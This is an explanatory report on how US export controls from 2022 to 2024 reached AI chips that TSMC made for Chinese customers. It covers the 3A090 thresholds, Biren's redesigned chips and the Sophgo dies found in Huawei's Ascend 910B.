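# TSMC and the US export controls on AI chips, 2022 to 2024

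## How US rules reach chips made in Taiwan, and which chips they catch

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) is the world's largest foundry, a company that makes chips designed by its customers. Those customers have included Chinese firms that design artificial intelligence (AI) processors, which developers use to train and run large models. In October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, began restricting this business in steps, even though the factories are in Taiwan and the buyers are in China. At first, the restrictions depended on the chip's specifications and the customer's identity. After TSMC-made silicon was found in a Huawei product in 2024, BIS began to presume that an advanced chip is controlled unless set conditions are met.

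### Designer, foundry and packaging company

Several companies share the work of producing an AI chip. A chip designer, such as Nvidia in the United States or Huawei's subsidiary HiSilicon in China, draws up the circuit using electronic design automation software. It then sends the foundry a file that describes the chip layer by layer. The foundry builds those layers on a silicon wafer, which holds many dies (single pieces of processed silicon). A packaging and test company cuts up the wafer, mounts one or more dies in a package and checks that they work. Most leading AI chips also carry high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory that sits beside the processor and feeds it data quickly. TSMC does some of this packaging itself, but customers can have their wafers packaged elsewhere.

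The foundry handles a die, while the customer sells a finished chip, and the two can differ in computing power. CSET, a research centre on technology and security at Georgetown University, points out that a die in a multi-die package is weaker than the whole package. A lone die can be stronger than the product it ends up in, because companies often reduce performance during packaging and testing. A foundry cannot leave it to the packaging company to check whether a chip exceeds the US limits, because those limits also apply to wafers, finished or unfinished, once the chip's function is settled.

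### The foreign direct product rule

US export law covers goods that leave the United States and foreign goods that contain more than a certain share of controlled American content. A processor made in Taiwan may contain no American parts, but US law still reaches it through the tools used to make it. The foreign direct product rule extends export controls to goods made abroad with US technology, software or equipment.

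The October 2022 rule (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2022) describes two ways production can create this link. The item can be the direct product of listed US technology or software, or it can come from a plant that is itself such a product. A plant counts if just one "major component" is such a product, and the regulations define a major component as equipment essential to production, including testing equipment. A single essential tool derived from listed US technology, whether or not an American company built it, therefore brings everything it helps to produce within the rule's reach. TSMC's production lines contain many such tools.

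TSMC needs a licence only if the chip or its recipient also meets a second condition in the rule. Without this condition, every phone chip TSMC makes would need a licence.

### The Huawei precedent of 2020

BIS first used the rule against a foundry's customer in 2020. It had put Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, on the US Entity List in May 2019, which meant suppliers needed a licence to send Huawei controlled goods. But the listing covered only items that already fell under US export law, and most of what TSMC made for Huawei did not.

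A rule published in May 2020 closed that gap (Federal Register, 2020). BIS attached a footnote to the entries for Huawei and 114 of its affiliates outside the United States. A chip then needed a licence if Huawei had designed it, a foundry made it with essential equipment derived from US technology, and the supplier knew it was going to a Huawei company. The rule's example is a foreign company that makes chips in a foundry outside the United States, as TSMC does. Chips already in production on 15 May could still ship until 14 September.

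TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, told investors in July 2020 that the company had taken no new orders from Huawei since 15 May and did not plan to ship it wafers after 14 September, according to Caixin Global's *TSMC Cuts Off Computer Chip Sales to Huawei Under US Sanctions* (2020). The chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in TSMC's *Q2 2020 Earnings Call* (2020) that the company would "follow all the rules and regulations fully". He still expected revenue in dollars to grow by more than 20% that year, even with the new rules. TSMC stopped shipments to Huawei from 15 September 2020, according to its *2020 Annual Report*.

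The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (August 2020) listed more affiliates and amended the direct product rule again. In the version in force by 2022, the rule no longer depended on who had designed the chip. A supplier needed a licence if it knew that a Huawei company was a party to the deal, or that the item would go into something Huawei made, bought or ordered.

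### Two routes to a licence requirement

In October 2022 BIS widened the Entity List route and added a second route based on the chip's performance. Either route can apply on its own, so a foundry has to check both.

Entity List restrictions apply regardless of a chip's power. A committee of officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, joined where appropriate by the Treasury, adds organisations by majority vote and removes them by unanimous vote. To add one, it needs reasonable cause to believe, based on specific facts, that the organisation is involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy, or is at significant risk of becoming so. A listing covers chips made in Taiwan only if a footnote extends it to them. The Bureau of Industry and Security gave a new footnote of this kind to 28 already-listed Chinese organisations, including the chip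 developer Phytium, several national supercomputing centres and the AI companies SenseTime and Megvii. If TSMC knows that one of them is the buyer, an intermediary or the end user, it needs a licence to supply the chip.

The performance route applies to customers on no list at all. Suppose a designer in Shanghai orders an AI processor from TSMC for delivery to China:

1. TSMC makes the wafers with equipment that derives from listed US technology. This is true of practically anything the company makes.
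2. The chip meets the limits in 3A090, the entry in the US control list that defines restricted AI chips. Computers and circuit boards that contain such a chip count too.
3. TSMC knows that the chip will go to China, or into a product that will.
4. TSMC then needs a US licence to ship the chip, and BIS reviews the application with a presumption of denial.

CSET notes that "knowledge" here includes awareness that a violation is likely, and that what one employee knows legally counts as known to the whole firm.

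The third step became broader a year later. The October 2023 rule of the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023), in force from 17 November, also applies to deliveries outside China if one party to the transaction has its headquarters, or its ultimate parent company, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, including China. The Shanghai designer therefore cannot avoid the rule by having its chips delivered to a subsidiary in Germany.

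The rules also apply before manufacturing begins, through a control that CSET calls a "second gate". If a Chinese company uses US software to design a chip that meets the 3A090 limits, the design file needs a US licence before it leaves China. A foundry that uses an unlicensed file can become part of its customer's violation, so BIS advised recipients to confirm that a licence exists. CSET sees this control mainly as a deterrent that gives TSMC a reason to ask more questions before it takes on a Chinese customer.

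### The test of October 2022

Everything on the performance route depends on where 3A090 draws the line. In its first version the entry set two conditions, and a chip had to meet both:

- a total transfer rate of 600 gigabytes per second or more, in both directions together, over all inputs and outputs;
- a processing performance of 4,800 or more, calculated as trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation.

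The transfer rate measures how fast a chip can exchange data with other chips, excluding volatile memory such as HBM. The limit covers chips that "have or are programmable to have" the rate, so a designer could not avoid it by shipping a fast chip with a software cap that the buyer might later remove.

Multiplying by bit length puts chips that use different numerical precisions on one scale. The Bureau of Industry and Security explained that 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers give 4,800, as do 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. Separate paragraphs applied the 4,800 figure to analogue processors and to chips that mix several kinds of computing unit.

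### The test of October 2023

A year later BIS dropped the transfer rate altogether. It kept the performance measure under a new name, total processing performance (TPP), and added performance density. Companies had complained that the 2022 text allowed more than one way of counting operations. The Bureau of Industry and Security agreed, and tied the formula to one type of calculation, the multiply-accumulate (multiply two numbers and add a third), which makes up most of the work in AI:

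TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimetres

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate calculations per second, in trillions. The factor of 2 is there because data sheets by convention count each of these as two operations. The technical notes settle most of what remains:

- The bit length is that of the largest input to the multiplication. The 2022 text had counted outputs as well.
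- A chip with several processing units has the sum of their TPPs, and a chip that works at several bit lengths has the highest value any of them gives.
- Only dense matrices count. Some chips run faster by skipping zeros in the data, and the higher speeds that manufacturers advertise for this are left out.
- The applicable die area is the area of all logic dies made on a process node with non-planar transistors. A process node is the label of a manufacturing generation, and in practice this means 16 nm and more advanced nodes.

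According to CSET, a Commerce Department official later clarified that on-chip caches count towards the area but separate memory stacks do not. A designer cannot lower the density figure by placing HBM, or a large die made on an old process, next to the processor.

The new 3A090 has a stricter paragraph, .a, and a milder one, .b.

| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density | Data-centre chip bound for China |
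|---|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any | licence, presumption of denial |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | licence, presumption of denial |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 | advance notice to BIS |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 | advance notice to BIS |

3A090 does not cover chips with a TPP below 4,800 that the maker has neither designed nor marketed for data centres. This excludes most gaming processors. To decide whether the exclusion applies, BIS can look at features such as a high-bandwidth connection socket, and at the maker's press releases and data sheets.

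The notice in the last column is required by a licence exception called Notified Advanced Computing. The exception covers data-centre chips under 3A090.b, and chips for other uses with a TPP of 4,800 or more. CSET gives Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming processor as an example. Before a shipment to China, the exporter notifies BIS, which has 25 days to consult other agencies and can refuse, so CSET calls the procedure an expedited licence. The exception is not available for military users and does not override the Entity List.

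BIS has since adjusted these provisions. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024) corrected errors in the 2023 rules, effective 4 April 2024. The same rule split the exception in two, creating a separate one called Advanced Computing Authorized, according to EMSNow's *Correcting and Clarifying Export Controls Issued on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing*. BIS also changed the licence requirement attached to 3A090 in January 2025 and corrected that change in February (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025).

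### The Nvidia A100 under both tests

Nvidia's A100, a data-centre processor that TSMC makes on a 7 nm node, illustrates how the rules' numerical thresholds apply. Nvidia lists its peak speed as 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers for dense matrices, its bandwidth to other processors as 600 gigabytes per second, and its die area as 826 square millimetres.

The A100 narrowly meets both conditions of the 2022 test, so exporting it to China requires a licence. It performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and 312 × 16 is 4,992, above the threshold of 4,800. Its links reach the required 600 gigabytes per second.

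For the 2023 test, 312 trillion operations correspond to 156 trillion multiply-accumulates:

TPP = 2 × 156 × 16 = 4,992

performance density = 4,992 ÷ 826 ≈ 6.04

The A100 falls under 3A090.a on two separate grounds, because its TPP exceeds 4,800 and its performance density exceeds 5.92. Its TPP is still 4,992 when calculated with 8-bit numbers, because the chip performs twice as many operations on numbers half as long.

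If Nvidia leaves the processor unchanged but slows the links to 400 gigabytes per second, the chip no longer meets both of the 2022 conditions for control and can go to China with all its computing power. The change has no effect under the 2023 test, which does not include link speed. Nvidia had legally designed its chips for the Chinese market around the link limit, and CSET observes that this was the parameter BIS removed. Slower links do hinder training when thousands of chips work on one model and constantly exchange results. But BIS concluded that they did not hinder it enough, and wrote that certain chips below the 2022 limits offered "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models.

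### Why density matters

With the link condition gone, a designer could still have tried to get TPP under 4,800 by making smaller chips and selling more of them. The Bureau of Industry and Security gave this as its reason for adding performance density. If the A100 were cut into two equal dies, each would have a TPP of 2,496 and an area of 413 square millimetres. Because TPP and area would both halve, the density would stay at 6.04, and 3A090.a would still cover each die. It would also cover the dies if the A100 were cut into three equal pieces, each with a TPP of 1,664.

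Splitting the chip into four gives each piece a TPP of 1,248, below the floor of 1,600, so the density test does not prevent splitting altogether. However, CSET explains that TPP and density apply at the highest level of integration, up to and including a circuit board. The 2022 rules also applied at that level. If the designer puts the four pieces in one package or on one board, their total TPP is 4,992 again. They stay outside the control only as separate boards, and the buyer then has to connect four times as many devices to get the same computing power.

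A designer can also lower a chip's density by spreading its computing power over more silicon, but this is expensive. A data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,700 falls outside 3A090.a if its area exceeds about 794 square millimetres, but 3A090.b then covers it. To avoid that paragraph as well, it would need a density below 1.6, which requires more than 2,900 square millimetres of advanced silicon, over three times the area of the A100. The rule does leave room for large, relatively weak chips, since a die of 750 square millimetres is enough to keep a chip with a TPP just below 2,400 out of both paragraphs.

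Lowering the TPP limit to 1,600 instead would have been simpler, but CSET argues that it would also have caught discontinued data-centre chips and consumer gaming chips that the government did not want to control. Density is a rough proxy for how modern a chip is. A chip with a TPP of 2,000 and an 800-square-millimetre die has a density of 2.5 and is not restricted. If the same TPP came from a die half that size, the density would be 5.0 and the chip would fall under 3A090.b.

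### The warning signs for foundries

These calculations depend on the chip's performance, which the customer knows but the foundry may not. According to CSET, foundries lack the technology to screen incoming design files for TPP and density, and rely mainly on what their customers tell them.

The 2023 rule added five warning signs, or "red flags", to BIS's guidance for exporters. A red flag does not prohibit a sale, but it obliges the supplier to investigate before going ahead. Four of the five concern what a customer is up to:

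- Before 7 October 2022 it advertised that it could develop or produce advanced chips.
- It denies that the goods are for advanced chip production, although they have hardly any other use.
- It is known to supply companies involved with supercomputers in China or another embargoed country.
- It intends to develop or produce supercomputers or restricted chips in future.

The fifth flag, number 19 in the guidance, is for foundries. It applies when a plant that produces advanced chips takes an order from a company headquartered in Macau or an embargoed country, and the product will contain both HBM and more than 50 billion transistors. The A100 has HBM and about 54 billion transistors, so an order for it from such a company would raise the flag.

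The Bureau of Industry and Security allows a foundry two ways to work out a chip's transistor count without trusting the customer. The quicker way is to multiply the transistor density of the process node by the area of the die. This tends to overstate the count, so a result below the threshold is enough to show that the die is under it. At 90 million transistors per square millimetre, for instance, any single die smaller than about 555 square millimetres is below the threshold. For closer cases, the foundry can run standard verification software on the design file. If it knows that several dies will share a package, it adds up the transistors on the dies it makes and may ignore those on dies from other manufacturers.

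A foundry that sees the flag can ask the customer for more information, and may proceed once it has confirmed that the chip is outside the controls. BIS encouraged foundries to try this before applying for a licence. CSET expected the flag to make evasion significantly harder for Chinese designers, but the flag has obvious gaps. A controlled chip does not trigger it if the chip has no HBM or if its TSMC-made dies total fewer than 50 billion transistors. BIS also stressed that the flag applies only where the foundry has knowledge that the criteria are met. In those cases TSMC still had to rely on its customer's figures for the chip.

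## Biren and the chips designed to stay under the limit

Biren Technology, a Shanghai company that designs AI processors, reportedly lost its production at TSMC within three weeks of the October 2022 rule. Its chips far exceeded the rule's threshold for computing power, so their legal status depended on its other condition, the rate at which they exchange data with other chips. Biren responded by lowering that rate slightly. A year later BIS dropped the condition and put Biren on the Entity List.

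### The company and its two chips

Biren was founded in 2019. Its founders include Zhang Wen, a former president of the AI company SenseTime, and Jiao Guofang, who had worked at Qualcomm and Huawei, according to The Standard's *China AI chip firm Biren to launch Hong Kong IPO*. In 2022 it was seeking new funds at a valuation of $2.7 billion, according to Bloomberg's *TSMC Suspends Work for Chinese Chip Startup Amid US Curbs* (2022). Caixin Global's *Cash Hungry China AI Companies Turn to Hong Kong Listings* (2025) puts its revenue that year at only 500,000 yuan.

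In August 2022, Biren presented its first processor, the BR100, at the chip industry's Hot Chips conference. The BR100 consists of two dies that TSMC makes on its 7 nm process and mounts side by side with four stacks of HBM. Chips and Cheese's *Hot Chips 34* (2022) gives a total die area of 1,074 square millimetres, or 537 per die, and 77 billion transistors. ServeTheHome's *Biren BR100 GPU for Datacenter Compute and AI Workloads* gives 477 square millimetres per die, which its reporter heard during the talk, but the smaller figure would not change any result below. On paper, the BR100 roughly matched Nvidia's H100, the successor to the A100, in the matrix calculations that dominate AI work, but it had less memory bandwidth.

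The BR104 is a cheaper product with one die instead of two. ServeTheHome noted that Biren did not need a new chip layout for it because it uses the same die. TSMC could therefore be making one kind of wafer for two products with different legal status.

### The figures under the 2022 test

SemiAnalysis' *How China’s Biren Is Attempting To Evade US Sanctions* gives each die a peak of 1,024 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers. The export rule multiplies that rate by the bit length, which gives 8,192 for the one-die BR104 and 16,384 for the two-die BR100, both above the threshold of 4,800. SemiAnalysis warned that Biren did not count operations quite as the rule did, and that the figures assume a clock speed of 1 GHz, which a designer can change. But the BR104 would have had to run at less than 60% of that speed to get under the threshold.

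The remaining limit was 600 gigabytes per second. The BR100 has eight links to other Biren processors, each carrying a combined 64 gigabytes per second in both directions, and a connection to the host computer that carries another 128. The table also includes the modified BR100 that Biren offered after the rule came out.

| | BR100 | BR100, modified | BR104 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations per second × bit length (threshold 4,800) | 16,384 | 16,384 | 8,192 |
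| Links to other processors, GB/s | 512 | 448 | 256 |
| Connection to host, GB/s | 128 | 128 | 128 |
| Total transfer rate, GB/s (threshold 600) | 640 | 576 | 384 |

On this count the original BR100 needs a licence for China and the other two versions do not. But the count leaves out the link that joins the two dies inside the BR100, which runs at 896 gigabytes per second. If "integrated circuit" in the rule means the finished package, this link is internal and does not matter. If it means a single die, the link alone exceeds the limit, and every version meets both conditions. The BR104 does not use the link, but its die still has the circuitry for it. SemiAnalysis found nothing in the government's documents to settle whether the rule meant dies or packages, or whether disabled parts of a chip counted.

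### The suspension of October 2022

Biren had advertised its chips' speed at an awkward time. On 9 September 2022 it announced that the BR104 had beaten Nvidia's A100 in MLPerf, an industry benchmark. Peddie pointed out in *China's Biren to feel the heat of US sanctions* that this was less than two weeks after the US government had ordered Nvidia to stop exporting the A100 to China.

Bloomberg reported on 21 October that Biren had examined its specifications and concluded that the BIS rule of 7 October did not cover the chips TSMC made for it. eeNews Analog's *TSMC stops work on Chinese AI chip amid sanctions confusion* cites an earlier report that TSMC had reached the same conclusion. Days later, Bloomberg reported that TSMC had suspended production for Biren and had not yet decided whether the chips met the threshold.

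The account of the suspension comes from one unnamed person, who said TSMC acted because of public information that Biren's products outperformed the A100. That is a reason for suspicion, but it does not settle whether the export rule covered the chips, because a benchmark result does not measure the transfer rate. The BR104, which Biren had boasted about, was also the chip with the stronger case for being outside the rule.

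Neither TSMC nor the US Commerce Department confirmed the suspension. A TSMC representative told Bloomberg that the company complies with all relevant rules, and declined to comment further. Earlier that month, when asked about China, its chief executive, C.C. Wei, had said that TSMC "will continue to serve all customers around the world". A Commerce Department spokesperson would not discuss individual companies but said the department expected all of them to comply, and that BIS was making a "vigorous outreach effort" to explain the rule.

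In Peddie's view, Biren could restart production either by proving that its chips did not meet both thresholds or by getting a US export licence.

### Slower links at Biren and Alibaba

In November 2022 the Financial Times, citing six people, reported that Biren and the internet company Alibaba were redesigning chips to comply with US export controls. According to TechNode's *Alibaba and Biren slow chip performance to bypass US sanctions* (2022), which summarises the report, Biren had changed the BR100's transfer rate from 640 to 576 gigabytes per second and hoped that TSMC would produce the redesigned chip. An unnamed senior engineer at Biren told the newspaper that there were "several ways" to calculate the rate.

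According to SemiAnalysis, Biren changed the chip by cutting its links to other processors from eight to seven. The loss was small because Biren's servers hold eight processors, each linked directly to the other seven. The modified chip kept all of its computing power and could still work at full speed with the other seven in its server. Before the rule, a Biren employee had told SemiAnalysis that the company planned to use all eight links, both within a server and between servers.

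SemiAnalysis called this an attempt to evade the sanctions and argued that BIS should restrict both chips. It said the US government could not verify that Biren had disabled the eighth link. It also thought that packaging companies in China could take BR104s apart and assemble BR100s from the dies. That idea is speculative, and SemiAnalysis offered no evidence that anyone had tried it. But it shows why a foundry could not determine whether the export limit applied by reading the finished product's data sheet.

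There is less evidence on Alibaba. A person familiar with its chip unit, T-Head, told the Financial Times that the team was studying how to alter a new 5 nm AI chip, a change that could take months and cost more than $10 million. T-Head said that its core products were only for Alibaba's own use and complied with all relevant regulations. If the chip met both thresholds, the 2022 rule would still have covered it, because the rule applied to any delivery to China.

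It is unclear whether TSMC resumed production for Biren. The Standard dates Biren's loss of TSMC to the 2023 Entity List decision, which would fit an earlier resumption, but it mentions no deliveries between the suspension and that decision. Neither company is known to have announced a resumption.

### October 2023

The new thresholds made Biren's redesign useless. The test no longer included transfer rate, so the number of links didn't matter, and the chips' TPPs of 16,384 and 8,192 put both in 3A090.a. Their performance density is about 15.3, against a limit of 5.92. To take the BR104's die out of 3A090 altogether by slowing it down, Biren would have had to cut its TPP below about 1,718 (the density limit of 3.2 multiplied by 537 square millimetres), giving up 79% of its computing power.

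The change also covered the chips that Nvidia had adapted for China, the A800 and H800, as the law firm Simpson Thacher (2023) told its clients.

The new warning sign for foundries would apply to only one of Biren's two chips, the BR100, which has 77 billion transistors. The BR104 has about 38.5 billion on its single die, so an order for it would not trigger the warning, even though its TPP is well above 4,800.

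The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Entity List Additions* (2023), published on 19 October, listed Biren and the Beijing graphics-chip designer Moore Threads, along with their affiliates, for a total of 13 entities. Licence applications for these entities faced a presumption of denial, and a footnote to their entries extended the controls to chips made abroad. TSMC therefore needed a licence to make even a slow chip for Biren. Biren said in an open letter that it strongly opposed the decision and would appeal, as Gao reported for the trade news service JW Insights.

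### Biren without TSMC

Biren kept selling chips and had three AI chips on the market by late 2025, all launched between 2023 and 2025, according to Caixin Global. It planned to release its next, the BR20X, in 2026. The prospectus for its Hong Kong listing named US trade restrictions as a financial risk, and the company now stresses its reliance on domestic supply chains, according to Tom's Hardware's *Biren kicks off Hong Kong IPO*. This suggests a move to Chinese manufacturing but does not establish which foundry makes which chip.

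Biren's sales were slow at first. Revenue was 337 million yuan in 2024 but only 58.9 million in the first half of 2025, with a net loss of 1.6 billion, according to Yicai's *Chinese GPU Maker Biren Seeks Up to USD630 Million*. Sales then rose sharply. Tom's Hardware's *China's AI accelerator supplier Biren posts 2,000% year-over-year revenue growth* reports $154 million for 2025, nearly all of it in the second half, and $184 million in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware credits the export controls, because Nvidia and other American companies had stopped supplying their AI processors to China. The controls thus removed Biren's strongest competitors as well as its foundry. Biren still had less than 3% of the Chinese market in 2025, and it lost $56 million in the first half of 2026.

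Biren's shares began trading on 2 January 2026, and by July it was seeking more capital. *China’s Biren seeks US$900m to fund GPU push and challenge Nvidia* (Cao, 2026) reported that 60% of the new capital would go towards commercialising and mass-producing Biren's next generation of chips. The company is also working on the links between processors, the feature it had once cut back, because connecting more chips can partly make up for not having the fastest ones. *Chinese chip start-up Biren bets on light-based ‘supernodes’ to match Nvidia* (Cao, 2026) reported that it uses optical connections to join more than 1,000 processor cards in one cluster.

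### Did TSMC refuse lawful orders?

Companies and other commenters told BIS that the 2022 rule would make suppliers turn down legal business. One wrote that firms without specialist knowledge would "over-comply" out of caution and restrict trade that the rule did not cover. Another warned that many foreign manufacturers would break the rule through simple misunderstanding, because they now had to know so much about their customers and the final use of their products.

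The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) answered them in the 2023 rule. It denied that only a handful of experts could understand the controls, but it accepted much of the criticism. It replaced the ambiguous way of counting operations, agreed that the rules had increased the burden on foreign manufacturers, and broadened a model certificate that companies in a supply chain can give one another. Its answer on the transfer rate, the point that mattered most to Biren, was muddled. A commenter had asked how to calculate the rate over all inputs and outputs. BIS replied that it was keeping this parameter, but the new thresholds do not include it.

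How well the charge fits TSMC depends on the chip. The original BR100 exceeded both limits even by the count most favourable to Biren, so TSMC could not lawfully deliver it to China without a licence. The BR104 and the modified BR100 are less clear. Both chips were legal if only the connections leaving the package counted, and in that case a suspension that covered them stopped lawful orders. BIS's later tightening of the rules does not show that these chips were already illegal, since BIS was closing a legal gap.

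TSMC nevertheless had good reasons to wait. Under US law, a company that is aware a violation is likely is treated as knowing about it, and here the customer had changed a published specification by just enough to pass, in a way that nobody outside the company could easily check. A violation can bring heavy fines, and BIS can also bar an offender from receiving US goods, which would be disastrous for a foundry that depends on American equipment. By waiting, TSMC risked losing the orders of a start-up with hardly any revenue. It could also reverse a suspension later, unlike a delivery of chips.

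These incentives would have existed under a clearer rule too, but they were decisive because the rule was vague. If BIS had said in October 2022 whether the link between the dies counted, TSMC could have answered most of the question from the chip's design. The 2023 formulas removed that ambiguity but gave foundries no independent way to learn what a customer would do with its dies after they left the factory.

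## How TSMC-made chips reached Huawei, and the halt of November 2024

In October 2024, TSMC told the US and Taiwanese authorities that a chip it had made for a customer might have ended up with Huawei, a restricted company that TSMC had stopped supplying four years earlier. The customer was Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that was not on the Entity List at the time. Within weeks, the US Commerce Department had stopped TSMC from supplying a whole class of its Chinese customers.

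### What a foundry can see

A foundry relies on its customer to tell it how a chip will perform and who will eventually use it. The design file does not identify the end user.

This makes it easy to place an order on someone else's behalf. If a designer that isn't on any list orders a die and passes the wafers to a listed company, the foundry does the same work as it would for an honest order. The die gets its brand name later, during packaging. To discover the real user, the foundry would have to trace its dies after delivery or take apart products on the market.

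The restriction on Huawei applies only if the supplier knows that Huawei is involved, so a foundry won't know to apply for a licence if a chip designer hides that Huawei is the real buyer. But the foundry can still be held responsible if it had good reason to doubt what the designer told it.

### The die in the Ascend 910B

In 2024, TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart to analyse them, opened up Huawei's Ascend 910B, then the most advanced AI processor available from a Chinese company. One of the several dies in its package came from TSMC. According to a Reuters report in The Japan Times (2024), TechInsights told TSMC before publishing its findings, and TSMC then notified the Commerce Department.

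Other accounts give TSMC more credit. Li's *TSMC flags potential Huawei chip violation to US, raising export control concerns* reports that TSMC went to the authorities after receiving a suspicious order for a chip that resembled the Huawei processor. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest AI processors were allegedly made by TSMC* reports that TSMC had uncovered an attempt to order through a proxy and refused it. TSMC may well have caught a late order, but it had not caught the earlier ones, since its die was already inside a product that Huawei was selling.

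TSMC suspended shipments to Sophgo because a chip it had made for the company matched the die found in a Huawei accelerator. Sophgo designs AI chips for specific tasks such as video analysis, according to heise's *Mystery surrounding TSMC chips in Huawei accelerators*. Its co-founders reportedly include Micree Zhan, the head of Bitmain, a large maker of cryptocurrency mining machines. The article called any involvement with Huawei surprising, because Bitmain depends on TSMC's modern processes and could hardly do without them.

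Sophgo denied the connection. According to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments*, it said it obeyed the law and had no direct business relationship with Huawei, and it sent TSMC a report on its internal investigation. A denial of direct links does not rule out a sale through an intermediary. In January 2025 the Commerce Department put Sophgo on the Entity List. The listing does not prove that Sophgo knowingly supplied Huawei, and it is still unclear how the dies got from Sophgo to Huawei.

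China's Ministry of Commerce later put TechInsights on its blacklist, the Unreliable Entity List, for reporting on the case, according to American Affairs.

### How many dies Huawei obtained

Estimates of how much Huawei had obtained grew quickly. In autumn 2024, SemiAnalysis wrote that Huawei had obtained thousands of advanced wafers through Sophgo, Bitmain and other Chinese design firms. It considered this volume low compared with what SMIC, China's largest foundry, was making for Huawei.

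By April 2025 the firm had reversed that view. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) wrote in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* that TSMC had made the vast majority of the dies in the Ascend 910B and its successor, the 910C, which combines two 910B dies. Every unit that the US government, TechInsights and others had obtained contained TSMC dies. Patel, Nishball and Xie estimated that TSMC had made 2.9 million of these dies, from about $500 million of 7 nm wafers that Huawei bought through Sophgo.

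Two other estimates are of similar size. Lennart Heim, a researcher at the think tank RAND, told Reuters that TSMC had made nearly three million chips that matched Sophgo's design and likely ended up with Huawei. Government officials gave the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, a lower figure of more than two million dies for its paper *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*.

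The die measures 665.61 square millimetres, and CSIS calculates that about 80 fit on a wafer. Two million dies therefore take at least 25,000 wafers, and 2.9 million take more than 36,000. SemiAnalysis's early estimate of a few thousand wafers would have yielded a few hundred thousand dies, so it later raised its estimate roughly tenfold.

The gap between two million and 2.9 million matters less, because "more than 2 million" is a minimum and does not contradict the higher number. The estimates may also treat defective dies differently. When Nvidia moved its processors to TSMC's 7 nm process in 2020, only about 41.5% of the dies were free of defects, according to CSIS, although a die with a defect can often still be sold in a slower version. Patel and colleagues equate the 2.9 million dies with 800,000 910Bs and 1.05 million 910Cs, which allows for no losses. CSIS calculates that two million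 dies would be enough for a million 910Cs, but its industry sources said that about a quarter of these fail during packaging, which would leave about 750,000.

None of these figures comes with shipping records. TSMC has mentioned only "one type" of chip and given no quantity. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing power, also reports roughly $500 million of wafers bought through Sophgo and dates the purchases to 2024, but it shows no separate calculation, so its figure may not be independent.

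In describing how the chips reached Huawei, CSIS refers to "shell companies", while the later SemiAnalysis estimate names only Sophgo. The term "shell company" fits Sophgo poorly if Sophgo had a real business in AI chips. An established chip designer is also better cover than a shell company, because its orders for AI chips look normal.

Huawei stockpiled many of the dies and used them over time. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) call this stock a "die bank" and say Huawei relied on it through 2024 and 2025, when SMIC was still struggling to increase production. In September 2025 they expected it to run out within nine months. In Epoch AI's model, Huawei uses the last of it in 2026.

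### The letter of November 2024

The Commerce Department sent TSMC an is-informed letter before finding out how the dies had reached Huawei. Such a letter imposes a licence requirement on one company without a published rule. The Hindu's *U.S. ordered TSMC to halt shipments to China of chips* (2024), a Reuters story, reports that the letter covered certain chips bound for China, made at 7 nm or below, that power AI accelerators or graphics processors. TSMC told the affected customers that it would suspend shipments from 11 November.

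The account of the letter comes from one person familiar with it, and the Commerce Department declined to comment, so the letter's exact definitions are unknown. As described, the letter restricted chips by process node and type, not by the performance limits of 3A090. It would have covered an AI accelerator that TSMC made at 7 nm even if the Chinese designer had deliberately kept it below those limits.

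It is not publicly known which customers lost their supply. Reuters wrote that the order affected many more companies than Sophgo but did not name them. Three days before the halt, the Chinese trade site Ijiwei had reported that TSMC was notifying Chinese companies that design AI chips and graphics processors. The halt apparently did not affect phone chips, since Patel, Kourabi and colleagues wrote in September 2025 that TSMC was still making phone processors for Oppo and Xiaomi.

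Sending a letter was faster for the department because a letter takes effect without a published rule. According to Reuters, the Biden administration had planned to publish an update to its China export rules in August 2024 and still had not done so in November. The broad halt also gave officials time to check whether other designers were passing chips to Huawei.

But a letter binds only the company that receives it. Samsung, which also runs a foundry, could still accept an order that TSMC had to refuse, provided the published rules allowed it. Customers also have to rely on the foundry to tell them the limits in a letter, whereas they can read a published rule themselves and plan their designs accordingly.

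The Commerce Department had sent such letters in 2022 to the chip designers Nvidia and AMD and to three makers of chipmaking equipment, and it later turned the restrictions into rules that applied to all companies. It did much the same after the TSMC letter by issuing the foundry due diligence rule in January 2025.

### TSMC's account

TSMC first responded publicly in October 2024, saying it had not supplied Huawei since mid-September 2020. It called itself a "law-abiding company" and said it had contacted the Commerce Department on its own initiative. It also said it was "not aware of TSMC being the subject of any investigation at this time", according to Tom's Hardware. When Reuters asked about the letter in November, the company repeated that it complied with all applicable export controls but would not say more.

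The last part of the October statement was out of date by April 2025, when Reuters reported that the Commerce Department was investigating TSMC's work for Sophgo. A TSMC spokesperson, Nina Kao, said the company was cooperating with the department and repeated that it had not supplied Huawei since mid-September 2020.

TSMC gave a fuller defence in its annual report for 2024, published on 18 April 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *TSMC Warns of Limits of Ability to Keep Its AI Chips* (2025). TSMC wrote that its role in the supply chain "inherently limits its visibility" into who uses the products that contain its chips, and for what, so it could not fully ensure that business partners or third parties would not divert them. In the same passage, it disclosed the October notification and warned investors there was "no assurance" that the authorities would find its business in compliance.

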